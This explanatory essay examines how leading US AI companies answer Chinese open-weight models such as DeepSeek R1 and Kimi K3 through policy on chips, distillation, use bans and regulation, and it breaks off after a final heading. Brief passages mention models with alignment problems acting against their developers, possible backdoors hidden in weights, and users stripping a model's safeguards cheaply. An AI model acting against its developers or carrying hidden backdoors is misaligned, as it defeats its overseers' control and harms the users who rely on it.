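# How leading AI companies answer open-model rivals through policy, and whether it replaces racing harder

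## Open-weight rivals and what leading AI companies can ask of governments

Since January 2025, several companies, most of them Chinese, have released AI models that anyone can download for free and that come close to the best American ones. These models compete with the US companies that sell access to the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies have responded with new models and lower prices. They and their allies in government have also responded through policy. Between them, they have accused Chinese developers of copying, pressed for tighter limits on chip sales and on the use of Chinese models, and argued that subsidized free models are a form of unfair trade. Observers disagree about the purpose of these policy efforts and about whether a company that gets its way in Washington keeps competing as hard as before.

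### Open and closed models

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer sets them during training, and they determine how the model responds to an input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model without going through its developer, and can train it further on their own data. Developers seldom also publish the training data or training code, so many specialists avoid calling these models "open source".

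The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers use the model over the internet and pay a subscription or a fee per token (a short word or a piece of one). The leaders are the companies at or near the frontier of AI that earn their money this way. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as betting that fees will pay back the huge cost of data centers and of training ever larger models. They can charge well above the cost of running a model because few others sell anything as good. Part of that margin only pays back the cost of training. Any remaining profit above what a competitive market would allow is rent.

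A free model that is almost as good as the leader's cuts the leader's profit by forcing down its price. Suppose the leader charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs $2 to run, and a rival publishes the weights of a model that is almost as good and also costs $2 to run. Any cloud company can now host the rival's model, and because the hosts have no training costs to recover, they can undercut each other until the price is just above $2. If c is that price and d is the most a customer will pay on top of it for the leader's better answers, reliability and support, the leader can charge at most c + d. It can accept the lower price, increase d by building something better, or ask a government to raise c or remove the open model as an option for customers.

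In practice d has been large. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, cites figures from MIT's Sloan School of Management for May to September 2025. Closed models then handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Their average price was $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of closed-model performance. Taboga attributes the premium to the tools that leaders build around a model, the difficulty of switching, and the need of customers such as banks and hospitals for a supplier they can hold to a contract. He concludes that open models shift rents within the AI industry rather than eliminate them, though a company that sells little besides access to a model could still lose a good deal.

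### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, published its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under the MIT License, which allows broad use, modification and redistribution. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. Its low price startled people. By Taboga's figures, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million of output, when OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training the underlying model at under $6 million, a figure that leaves out earlier research and that outside analysts have questioned.

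Investors concluded that the world would need fewer chips, and shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. The investors' conclusion was wrong, or at least premature. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper tokens led people to use far more of them.

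The second shock came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023. It announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing), claiming to have built the largest open-weight system in the world (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). It released the weights on 27 July (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, though only 104 billion are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, placed K3 third on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. US officials say that Moonshot copied from Anthropic's model to reach that level, which Moonshot denies.

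| Model, July 2026 | Developer | Weights | Index score | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 60 | $10 / $50 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | closed | 59 | $5 / $30 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | open | 57 | $3 / $15 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (US) | closed | 54 | $2 / $6 | $0.31 |
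| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | open | 51 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $0.32 |

The token prices come from Taboga, and the scores and task costs from Artificial Analysis. Task cost, in the last column, is the better guide to what a customer pays, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. On that measure, K3 cost a third as much as Fable 5 but only a tenth less than OpenAI's model, and Grok 4.5, a closed American model that scored three points lower, was far cheaper than either. K3 was a frontier model sold at roughly a frontier price, whereas R1 had undercut OpenAI by a factor of 27.

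Hosts did not bid that price down either. K3's license requires any business that sells access to models, and that together with its affiliates has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold comically low, since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. On the day of the release, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven hosts on OpenRouter, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. A month later, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting K3, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Analysts told Reuters that few customers would run such a large model on their own machines.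 The textbook account, in which an open model's price falls to its running cost, therefore fits R1 much better than K3. Moonshot has kept a margin, so the leading companies face a cheaper competitor more than a free one.

The largest share-price falls Taboga records around K3's announcement were at two other Chinese developers. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, fell 35% and MiniMax fell 17%, while Nvidia fell less than 5%. Taboga thinks investors were reacting to one more credible supplier at an existing price, but he warns that chip stocks fell more widely and fighting between the US and Iran resumed in the same days. By October Moonshot had a successor to K3, K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index and that Moonshot had promised to release the weights on 4 November.

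### How much American companies use Chinese models

In the week of 2 to 8 November 2026, Chinese models processed 116 trillion (55%) of the 210 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, their 28th consecutive week ahead of American models. These figures come from *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, which cautions that they count tokens, not money. Taboga estimates that the closed models of the four largest US laboratories fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, even as their own traffic there grew nearly fortyfold. But OpenRouter serves developers around the world who can easily change models, so its data probably overstate how far ordinary American companies have moved. No source covers all use, because nobody can count what people do with models they have downloaded.

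The other set comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic. It had a polling company survey 400 decision-makers at US firms in September 2026. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) that 89% of these firms' spending on open models went to Chinese ones, and that Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%. The 89% figure was widely repeated. 凤凰网科技 reported it alongside the survey's finding that open models made up only 4% of firms' total spending on models.

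Price explains most of the difference between the two pictures. Open models carried 19% of the firms' tokens, up from 11% a year before, but accounted for only about 4% of the bill, because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens against $0.70 for closed models. If the firms had bought all those tokens from closed sellers at closed prices, the closed sellers would have earned nearly a quarter more. The true loss of sales must be smaller, since much of that work would not have been worth doing at five times the price. Meanwhile, the combined share of enterprise AI spending that went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%. So far, open models have taken few sales from the leaders. Their effect on the price of everything else the leaders sell is harder to see and may matter more.

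Spending records also show a slow shift toward open models. Ramp, which handles company cards and expenses, found that 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some companies have made bigger changes. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up of 25 people that was spending more on Anthropic's Claude than on payroll, switched to a DeepSeek model in June and says its running costs fell by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, built its first in-house model on K3, according to Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper. As Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*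 (2026) noted just after K3 appeared, much office work, such as summarizing documents or routine coding, does not need the smartest model. Even the congressional chairmen investigating companies that use Chinese models acknowledge, in a letter accompanying the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that these models offer competitive capability, lower cost and more room to customize.

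### Four kinds of policy response

Protection here means any government measure that raises a rival's costs, cuts off its inputs or closes a market to it, whatever the motive. A rule that officials adopt purely out of fear of espionage is still protection if it has one of those effects.

Distillation rules limit a rival's access to a model's outputs. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common, and developers use it on their own models. The leading companies object to illicit distillation, in which a developer uses a competitor's model through false accounts or in breach of its terms of service. According to Chan, virtually all the major US laboratories have published reports of Chinese distillation and want Washington to act. He adds that it is hard to tell a large distillation campaign from legitimate use.

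Chip controls limit access to compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Export controls require a government license to sell or provide certain goods abroad, and the United States has applied them to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. The US can also target a single company through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties to which US exports need a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Compute is a weak point for Moonshot. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of capacity. Releasing open weights is partly a way around this shortage, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

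Limits on use apply to a rival's customers and range from bans on government devices to restrictions on private firms. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The report's recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

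Trade remedies act on price. In trade law, dumping means selling abroad below the home price or below cost, and the usual remedy is an extra duty on the import. Predatory pricing, a related idea in competition law, means selling below cost to drive out rivals, then raising prices to recoup the loss.

Stopping distillation or withholding chips may weaken the next Chinese model, but only limits on use directly affect the weights that American companies already have on their servers. The leading companies' interests also differ. Google sells closed models and also runs one of the clouds that Moonshot approached to host K3. Taboga notes that in July 2026 most US AI laboratories signed an open letter on the drawbacks of blanket bans on Chinese models, so a company may well want one of the four measures and oppose another.

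### Substitute, complement or neither

Racing harder means spending more on compute and research, releasing stronger models sooner, or cutting prices in answer to a rival. The central question is how a leading company's racing (R) changes when it gets or expects more protection (P), while the threat from rivals' models before any government intervention (T) stays the same. Protection is a substitute for racing if the company races less as a result, and a complement if it races more. It may also make no difference.

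Suppose a government bans Chinese models from a large part of the market. If protection substitutes for racing harder, the leading companies' compute and research budgets should grow more slowly than planned, their releases should become less frequent, and their prices should hold or rise. Lifting the ban should reverse these effects. If protection complements racing, the ban should bring larger budgets and faster releases, perhaps because investors lend more readily to a company whose revenue looks safe, or because each leader has more to win from the other leaders. If the two are unrelated, spending and release dates should follow rivals' launches and the supply of chips and capital, and should not shift when the policy changes.

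Lobbying and racing can rise together without either causing the other, because a launch like K3's gives a leading company reason to lobby Washington and hurry out its next model in the same month. Better evidence on whether one replaces the other would come from protection that changed for reasons unrelated to a rival's progress, such as a diplomatic bargain or a court ruling, or from comparing companies that gain unequally from the same measure. The effect also depends on whether a company has obtained protection or only asked for it. Lobbying costs very little next to a data center, so it cannot crowd out research through the budget. If a company does ease off, it is because it feels secure having protection or counting on it. The answer may also differ between forms of racing. A protected company could keep its prices high and put the extra money into a larger training run, in which case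 protection would be a substitute for price cuts and a complement to research.

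## The case that restrictions defend against theft and an authoritarian state

The leading companies and their allies in Congress defend these measures on national security grounds. They believe that China's government could use advanced AI to gain lasting military power over other countries, and that Chinese developers are catching up partly by using smuggled American chips and outputs copied from American models. If they are right, any advantage the companies gain over their rivals is a side effect of national defense.

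Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out this view in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. According to press reports, US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

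### The argument from military power

Amodei describes two "nightmare scenarios". The one that worries him most is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more thoroughly than before. He regards the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. The second is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model has serious alignment problems and acts against its developers' intentions.

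The case for restricting China rests mainly on the fear that a hostile authoritarian state could take the lead in AI and use it to gain military dominance. China lacks the chips to build such AI and makes up part of the shortfall by copying. Private companies cannot stop chip smuggling or copying, so the government has to.

Amodei supports the claim about military power with a speech by Vice President JD Vance and the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment. According to the passages he quotes, authoritarian regimes have used AI to strengthen their armed forces, and rivals' progress is eroding American advantages. Neither passage contains the further claim that military superiority could become permanent, which depends on a forecast. In its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could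 arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. A country that reaches that point a few months early might use the time to pull further ahead, including in weapons research. If AI adds to military strength more gradually, a lead of a few months matters much less, and so do measures to lengthen it.

Amodei's claim about chips relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so in his view it cannot build better models than the United States without American chips. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) had already pointed out that DeepSeek itself names chip restrictions as its main constraint. It also projected that by 2027 training on older chips could cost ten times as much as on the newest American ones.

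Distillation matters to this argument because it saves computing power, which partly undoes the chip controls. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House Select Committee on China that China is short of capital, talent and chips and must therefore compete increasingly by illegitimate means. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. By his own account, then, it can shorten the American lead but cannot bring about the outcome he fears most.

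He says least about why companies cannot deal with the problem themselves. That claim is easy to defend for chips. Anthropic has described smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters, and Chinese firms that keep setting up shell companies in third countries. A chipmaker cannot search luggage, and it earns money on every sale. The claim is weaker for distillation, which takes place through an AI company's own service. The company can check who its customers are, close accounts and limit what its model reveals. But such checks also burden honest customers and are not hard to evade. In a November 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had harvested outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. A company can shut out a distiller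 it catches but has little hope of punishing a firm in China, whereas a government can impose sanctions or cut off the firm's chips.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic sent the White House its proposals on 6 March 2025. OpenAI's followed on 13 March, submitted by Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Both took a position on the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department had published that January. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced American chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced some limits, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls. The table lists the main requests in these two submissions, in Anthropic's comments on the rule and in Amodei's post.

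| Date | From | Chips | Copying and theft | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | Control the H20, a chip designed for sale to China; require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries that host more than 50,000 American chips; review more small orders; fund enforcement | Better security at AI laboratories; limits on exporting "certain model weights" | None |
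| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | Keep the three tiers; admit more countries to the top one and lift its caps; possibly widen the controls on China | Security conditions for data centers abroad | Possible ban in those data centers |
| 30 April 2025 | Anthropic, to the Commerce Department | More chips for middle-tier countries with secure data centers; review more small orders; fund enforcement | None | None |
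| 27 July 2026 | Amodei's post | Sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment; stop smuggling and workarounds | Deter industrial-scale distillation | Opposes a ban |

Buyers in middle-tier countries could place small orders, for fewer than 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $40 million), without a license. Anthropic feared that smugglers would split large purchases into many orders just under the limit. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic's response to the finished plan, again called strict export controls a crucial next step.

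Neither company's March 2025 submission mentioned distillation. Anthropic's worry about theft was that spies would steal a model's weights, and its remarks on DeepSeek were about weapons. In its tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the asker clearly meant harm. Anthropic did not think R1's own capabilities threatened national security, but it concluded that the government should be able to test powerful models quickly, whether foreign or domestic. OpenAI took up distillation in a February 2026 memo, and by that July one of Amodei's three requests concerned it.

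OpenAI's language about DeepSeek was harsher. Lehane (2025) called the company "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker that the United States has largely shut out of its networks. He wrote that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses was risky because the Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate the models, and that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data. Lehane cited no evidence of a subsidy, and his case for state control rested on what the law allows. The warning about data also applies only to people who use DeepSeek's own app or paid service. A company that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers need not send DeepSeek anything, so the remaining risk is a flaw or bias in the model itself.

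Lehane's proposed ban was much narrower than this language suggests. It was one of several security conditions that "could" apply to data centers in top-tier countries, which under his plan would be American allies and others that commit to democratic principles in AI. It would bar Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, and Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether Lehane meant every Chinese model or only those with these faults. Buyers in middle-tier countries could get advanced chips by meeting the top-tier conditions, so the ban could have spread to their data centers too. Lehane did not ask for a general ban on use by American businesses. In its public summary of the submission, OpenAI (2025) listed strategies on regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI, but left out the ban.

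In making OpenAI's case for restrictions, Lehane cited a commercial benefit as well as security. He listed coordinated global bans on Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips, among the steps that would expand American companies' market share in top-tier countries.

Both companies also asked for help to build faster. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and OpenAI wanted tax credits, loans and quicker permits. OpenAI also cited competition with China to argue that training on copyrighted material should stay legal and that federal policy should override state AI laws. A company seeking protection so it could slow down would have little reason to ask for most of this. Still, these 2025 requests are weak evidence of how either company would behave once it felt safe from Chinese rivals.

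### Why Amodei rejects a ban on use by businesses

Controls on chips and action against distillation follow from the argument about military power, but, as Amodei says, a ban on American businesses using Chinese models does not. China's army can use a Chinese model whether or not American businesses do. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. A ban would also do little about cyberattacks or biological weapons, since the people who would use a model for these are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He acknowledges that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

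The record from 2025 supports Amodei's denial. Anthropic came closest to restricting open weights when it requested export limits on "certain model weights", which it presented as a way to keep American models from adversaries. But the chip controls and distillation measures he does support still count as protection, whatever his motive.

His reasoning leaves out the revenue a developer can earn from the use of its model. A developer earns nothing directly when a company downloads its weights and runs them for free, but Moonshot wants a share of what the big American clouds earn from hosting K3. If the clouds agree, American customers will help pay for Moonshot's next training run. Someone who fears a Chinese lead would then have a reason to limit use, at least when the developer gets paid for it.

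Amodei's remaining request, mandatory safety testing, comes from his fear of misuse rather than the argument about China. It would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. It would need China's agreement to be effective, and he thinks China could agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks with AI. Amodei agreed with the July open letter from technology companies that open-weight models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the opposite in biology, because a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defense takes years to develop and deploy.

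Testing requirements could restrict open models more than closed ones, because a developer can monitor and withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall published weights. Amodei wants to use tests to determine whether open models are riskier. A rule against releasing models that fail would amount to a ban on the open models that fail. Amodei could support that rule without contradicting his post, since he disclaims a ban on open-weight models "as a category".

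### Advocates who see danger in the use itself

Some advocates of restrictions think Americans' use of Chinese models is dangerous even if China never overtakes the United States. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) points out that Chinese developers remain subject to the country's National Intelligence Law even when they give their models away. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that widespread adoption gives the Communist Party leverage over foreign users and carries its ideology, along with security flaws, into their systems, even if nobody in Beijing acts.

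Republican senator Tom Cotton based two requests on this argument in a July 2026 letter to the commerce secretary. According to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he asked for a ban on Chinese models at government agencies and their contractors, and for strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He wrote that developers may have hidden backdoors in the weights and that auditing offers only limited assurance. As an example of how the risk might reach the government, the text released by his office describes defense contractors writing military software with Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Moonshot's Kimi.

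### The House committees' report

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, the two House committees' joint report of 20 November 2026, makes the most detailed version of this case. Over seven months the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and reviewed the companies' written responses and internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings, held closed roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics, and consulted cybersecurity executives and frontier AI developers. Those developers compete with the models under investigation, and part of the evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

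The company records are the most useful part of the report because they show how businesses use these models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes many of them, based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, defining such use as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees call the three companies illustrative, so the records do not show how common such use is.

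The two chairmen behind the report, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to earlier Chinese hardware. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI spread similarly among police forces, farmers and power companies until the government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

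Anysphere's experience supports the chairmen's concern about tracing. It built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. But the comparison with Huawei is weaker on removal. Removing Huawei's equipment required years and billions of dollars, while DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months and that it could move most other uses almost immediately. If Beijing cuts off later versions, a business can keep running weights it has already downloaded, though it might come to depend on the supply of new models. The chairmen note that developers are tightening their licenses and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

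The chairmen's evidence on hacking weighs against limiting American businesses' use of Chinese models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that the chairmen say had been "deemed too dangerous for general release" five months earlier. Users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A rule against banks using Chinese AI would not have helped, because the attacker was the one using it. Amodei makes this objection to a ban, and it supports his requests for testing and chip controls better than it supports limits on customers.

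The report makes 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defenses, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. To help buyers see what they are using, the committees want a standard for recording where a model comes from and an AI "bill of materials" that lists the models and other components in a product. The proposed limits on use cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. The chairmen warn about Airbnb and DoorDash, but they would restrict government and infrastructure much more than ordinary business.

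Of the recommendations, an American alternative fits the leaders' commercial interests least. The committees find that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want. The best American one came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) shows that the committees were already asking in July how to spare companies a choice between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that the report matters because it explains the risks of America not competing seriously in the market for low-cost open models.

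On the day the report came out, the chairmen asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. These developers include Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines. If one of them produced an open model as good and as cheap as K3, it would put the same pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, and neither company could call it a Chinese threat.

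## The case that restrictions shield leading companies from competition

Critics of the restrictions think the leading companies' real aim is to escape this pressure on prices. On 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot announced K3, David Sacks wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He meant OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also sells a lot of AI to businesses, so "duopoly" exaggerates, but a handful of companies do take most of the revenue. Sacks, an AI investor, had been President Trump's AI and crypto czar and still advised the White House. Axios quoted his post in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which reported that officials were again considering measures against Chinese models.

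### Regulatory capture

Sacks calls this regulatory capture, which happens when companies turn rules meant to benefit the public to their own advantage. It does not require dishonesty. Suppose a law requires $20 million of safety testing before each release. A company with $10 billion in revenue can pay for that, but a start-up with $30 million cannot, so the law removes a competitor even if it also makes AI safer. A rule that developers must be able to cut off dangerous users would also favor closed models, because developers cannot do that once they have published a model's weights.

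Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic since at least October 2025. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. On a podcast in March 2026, Sacks said Anthropic wanted to require Washington's permission for developers to release new models and for chipmakers to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. But he also said that ideology, rather than a wish to exclude competitors, might have motivated the company, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group. He expressed no such doubt in his July post.

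Anthropic wants a form of government approval. In June 2026 it proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that when K3 came out, Sacks responded that America would lose the AI race if it tied itself up in approvals that the rest of the world ignored. His argument is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture, because approvals that slowed Anthropic and OpenAI but not Moonshot would protect the two companies poorly. Anthropic also knew that government control could hurt it. That same June, the administration effectively forced it to take two of its models off the market, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

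Requiring approval would protect the leading companies only if it kept models like K3 from American customers or burdened smaller American developers more than large ones. Amodei has partly answered the concern about smaller developers by welcoming industry proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. But K3 is capable enough to need approval, so the requirement could still keep it from American customers.

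### Gurley's free-market argument

Bill Gurley, of the venture capital firm Benchmark, made a broader version of this argument before DeepSeek R1 existed. In a talk covered by Fortune (2023), he said AI incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source in their meetings with government "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". In March 2025, as OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for controls on Chinese rivals, he wrote that American AI companies should spend all their time innovating instead of "begging for protection from competition" (reposted by Malik, 2025).

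Gurley returned to the subject in the Washington Post after K3's announcement, arguing that nearly everyone in the AI economy has a reason to prefer an open foundation, except Anthropic and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed" (quoted in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players*, 2026). An op-ed excerpted in OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable* sets out the financial reasoning. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations near $1 trillion. Investors will accept those valuations only if they expect extraordinary profit margins, and free models are the fastest-growing threat to those margins. But companies have built profitable businesses on free software for three decades, so officials who treat open models as a danger are mistaking ordinary competition for a threat.

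The case is strongest on price. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* said in June that many start-ups cannot afford a "monopoly-level premium" for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. A good open model gives them an immediate alternative. The case is weaker on how the next model will be funded. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who leads policy at OpenAI, has called open source "decelerationist". One defense of that view is that free models reduce the profits that fund frontier research.

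In a 2025 remark, Gurley treated protection as a substitute for innovation. Lobbying costs companies so little that this is plausible only if the prospect of protection makes them feel safe enough to innovate less. Ball's remark suggests that companies sheltered from free models would instead invest more.

### The same tests for every model

*Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), an essay on the law and policy site Just Security, objects to measures that single out Chinese models. It argues that calling Chinese open models too risky and American ones safe is "using safety concerns as a smokescreen for protectionism".

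The essay proposes testing all highly capable models before and after release for risks of cyberattack, bioweapons and escape from human control. Models that passed could enter the US market, and regulators could withdraw any later found to be flawed. China could hardly call this unfair, because it already requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to submit a model to its internet regulator before offering it to the public. The US could test models without Beijing's cooperation, and its standards agency, NIST, has already done a preliminary analysis of K3. A company that believed a rival had stolen its intellectual property could go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. The company would have to prove its claim there, whereas sanctions can rest on officials' accusations.

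The essay acknowledges that this is close to Amodei's own request for mandatory testing. The disagreement is over distillation. Under Anthropic's policy, the essay argues, officials would probably approve open models from Nvidia or France's Mistral and ban Chinese ones based on unproven allegations. Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, similarly argues that a crackdown on distillation would amount to a ban if it cut off future Chinese releases, because businesses build on an open model expecting better versions to follow.

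A penalty for distillation could shield leading companies from competition, depending on whether it falls on the developer alone or also on the businesses that use its models. Amodei asked for measures to "deter" distillation without saying whom they should penalize, which left room for the suspicion that they would limit competition.

Giving Chinese and American models the same tests would leave a gap, though, because a test for help with bioweapons would not find a backdoor that Beijing had ordered a developer to hide. Attackers can misuse models from either country, so a rule that covers only Chinese models is a smokescreen if its purpose is to prevent misuse. The Chinese government's power over developers, however, is a reason to treat Chinese models differently. Advocates who worry about hidden backdoors therefore have a better case for singling out Chinese models than those who worry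 about hackers do.

Critics of protectionism also disagree about what to do instead. As a remedy, the Just Security essay cites a proposal from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported that Sacks called a FINRA for AI a "Trojan horse" in August because he expected its voluntary standards to become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage.

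### Two letters in one week

Opponents of a ban on Chinese models published two letters in the week after K3's announcement, and some accounts treat them as one.

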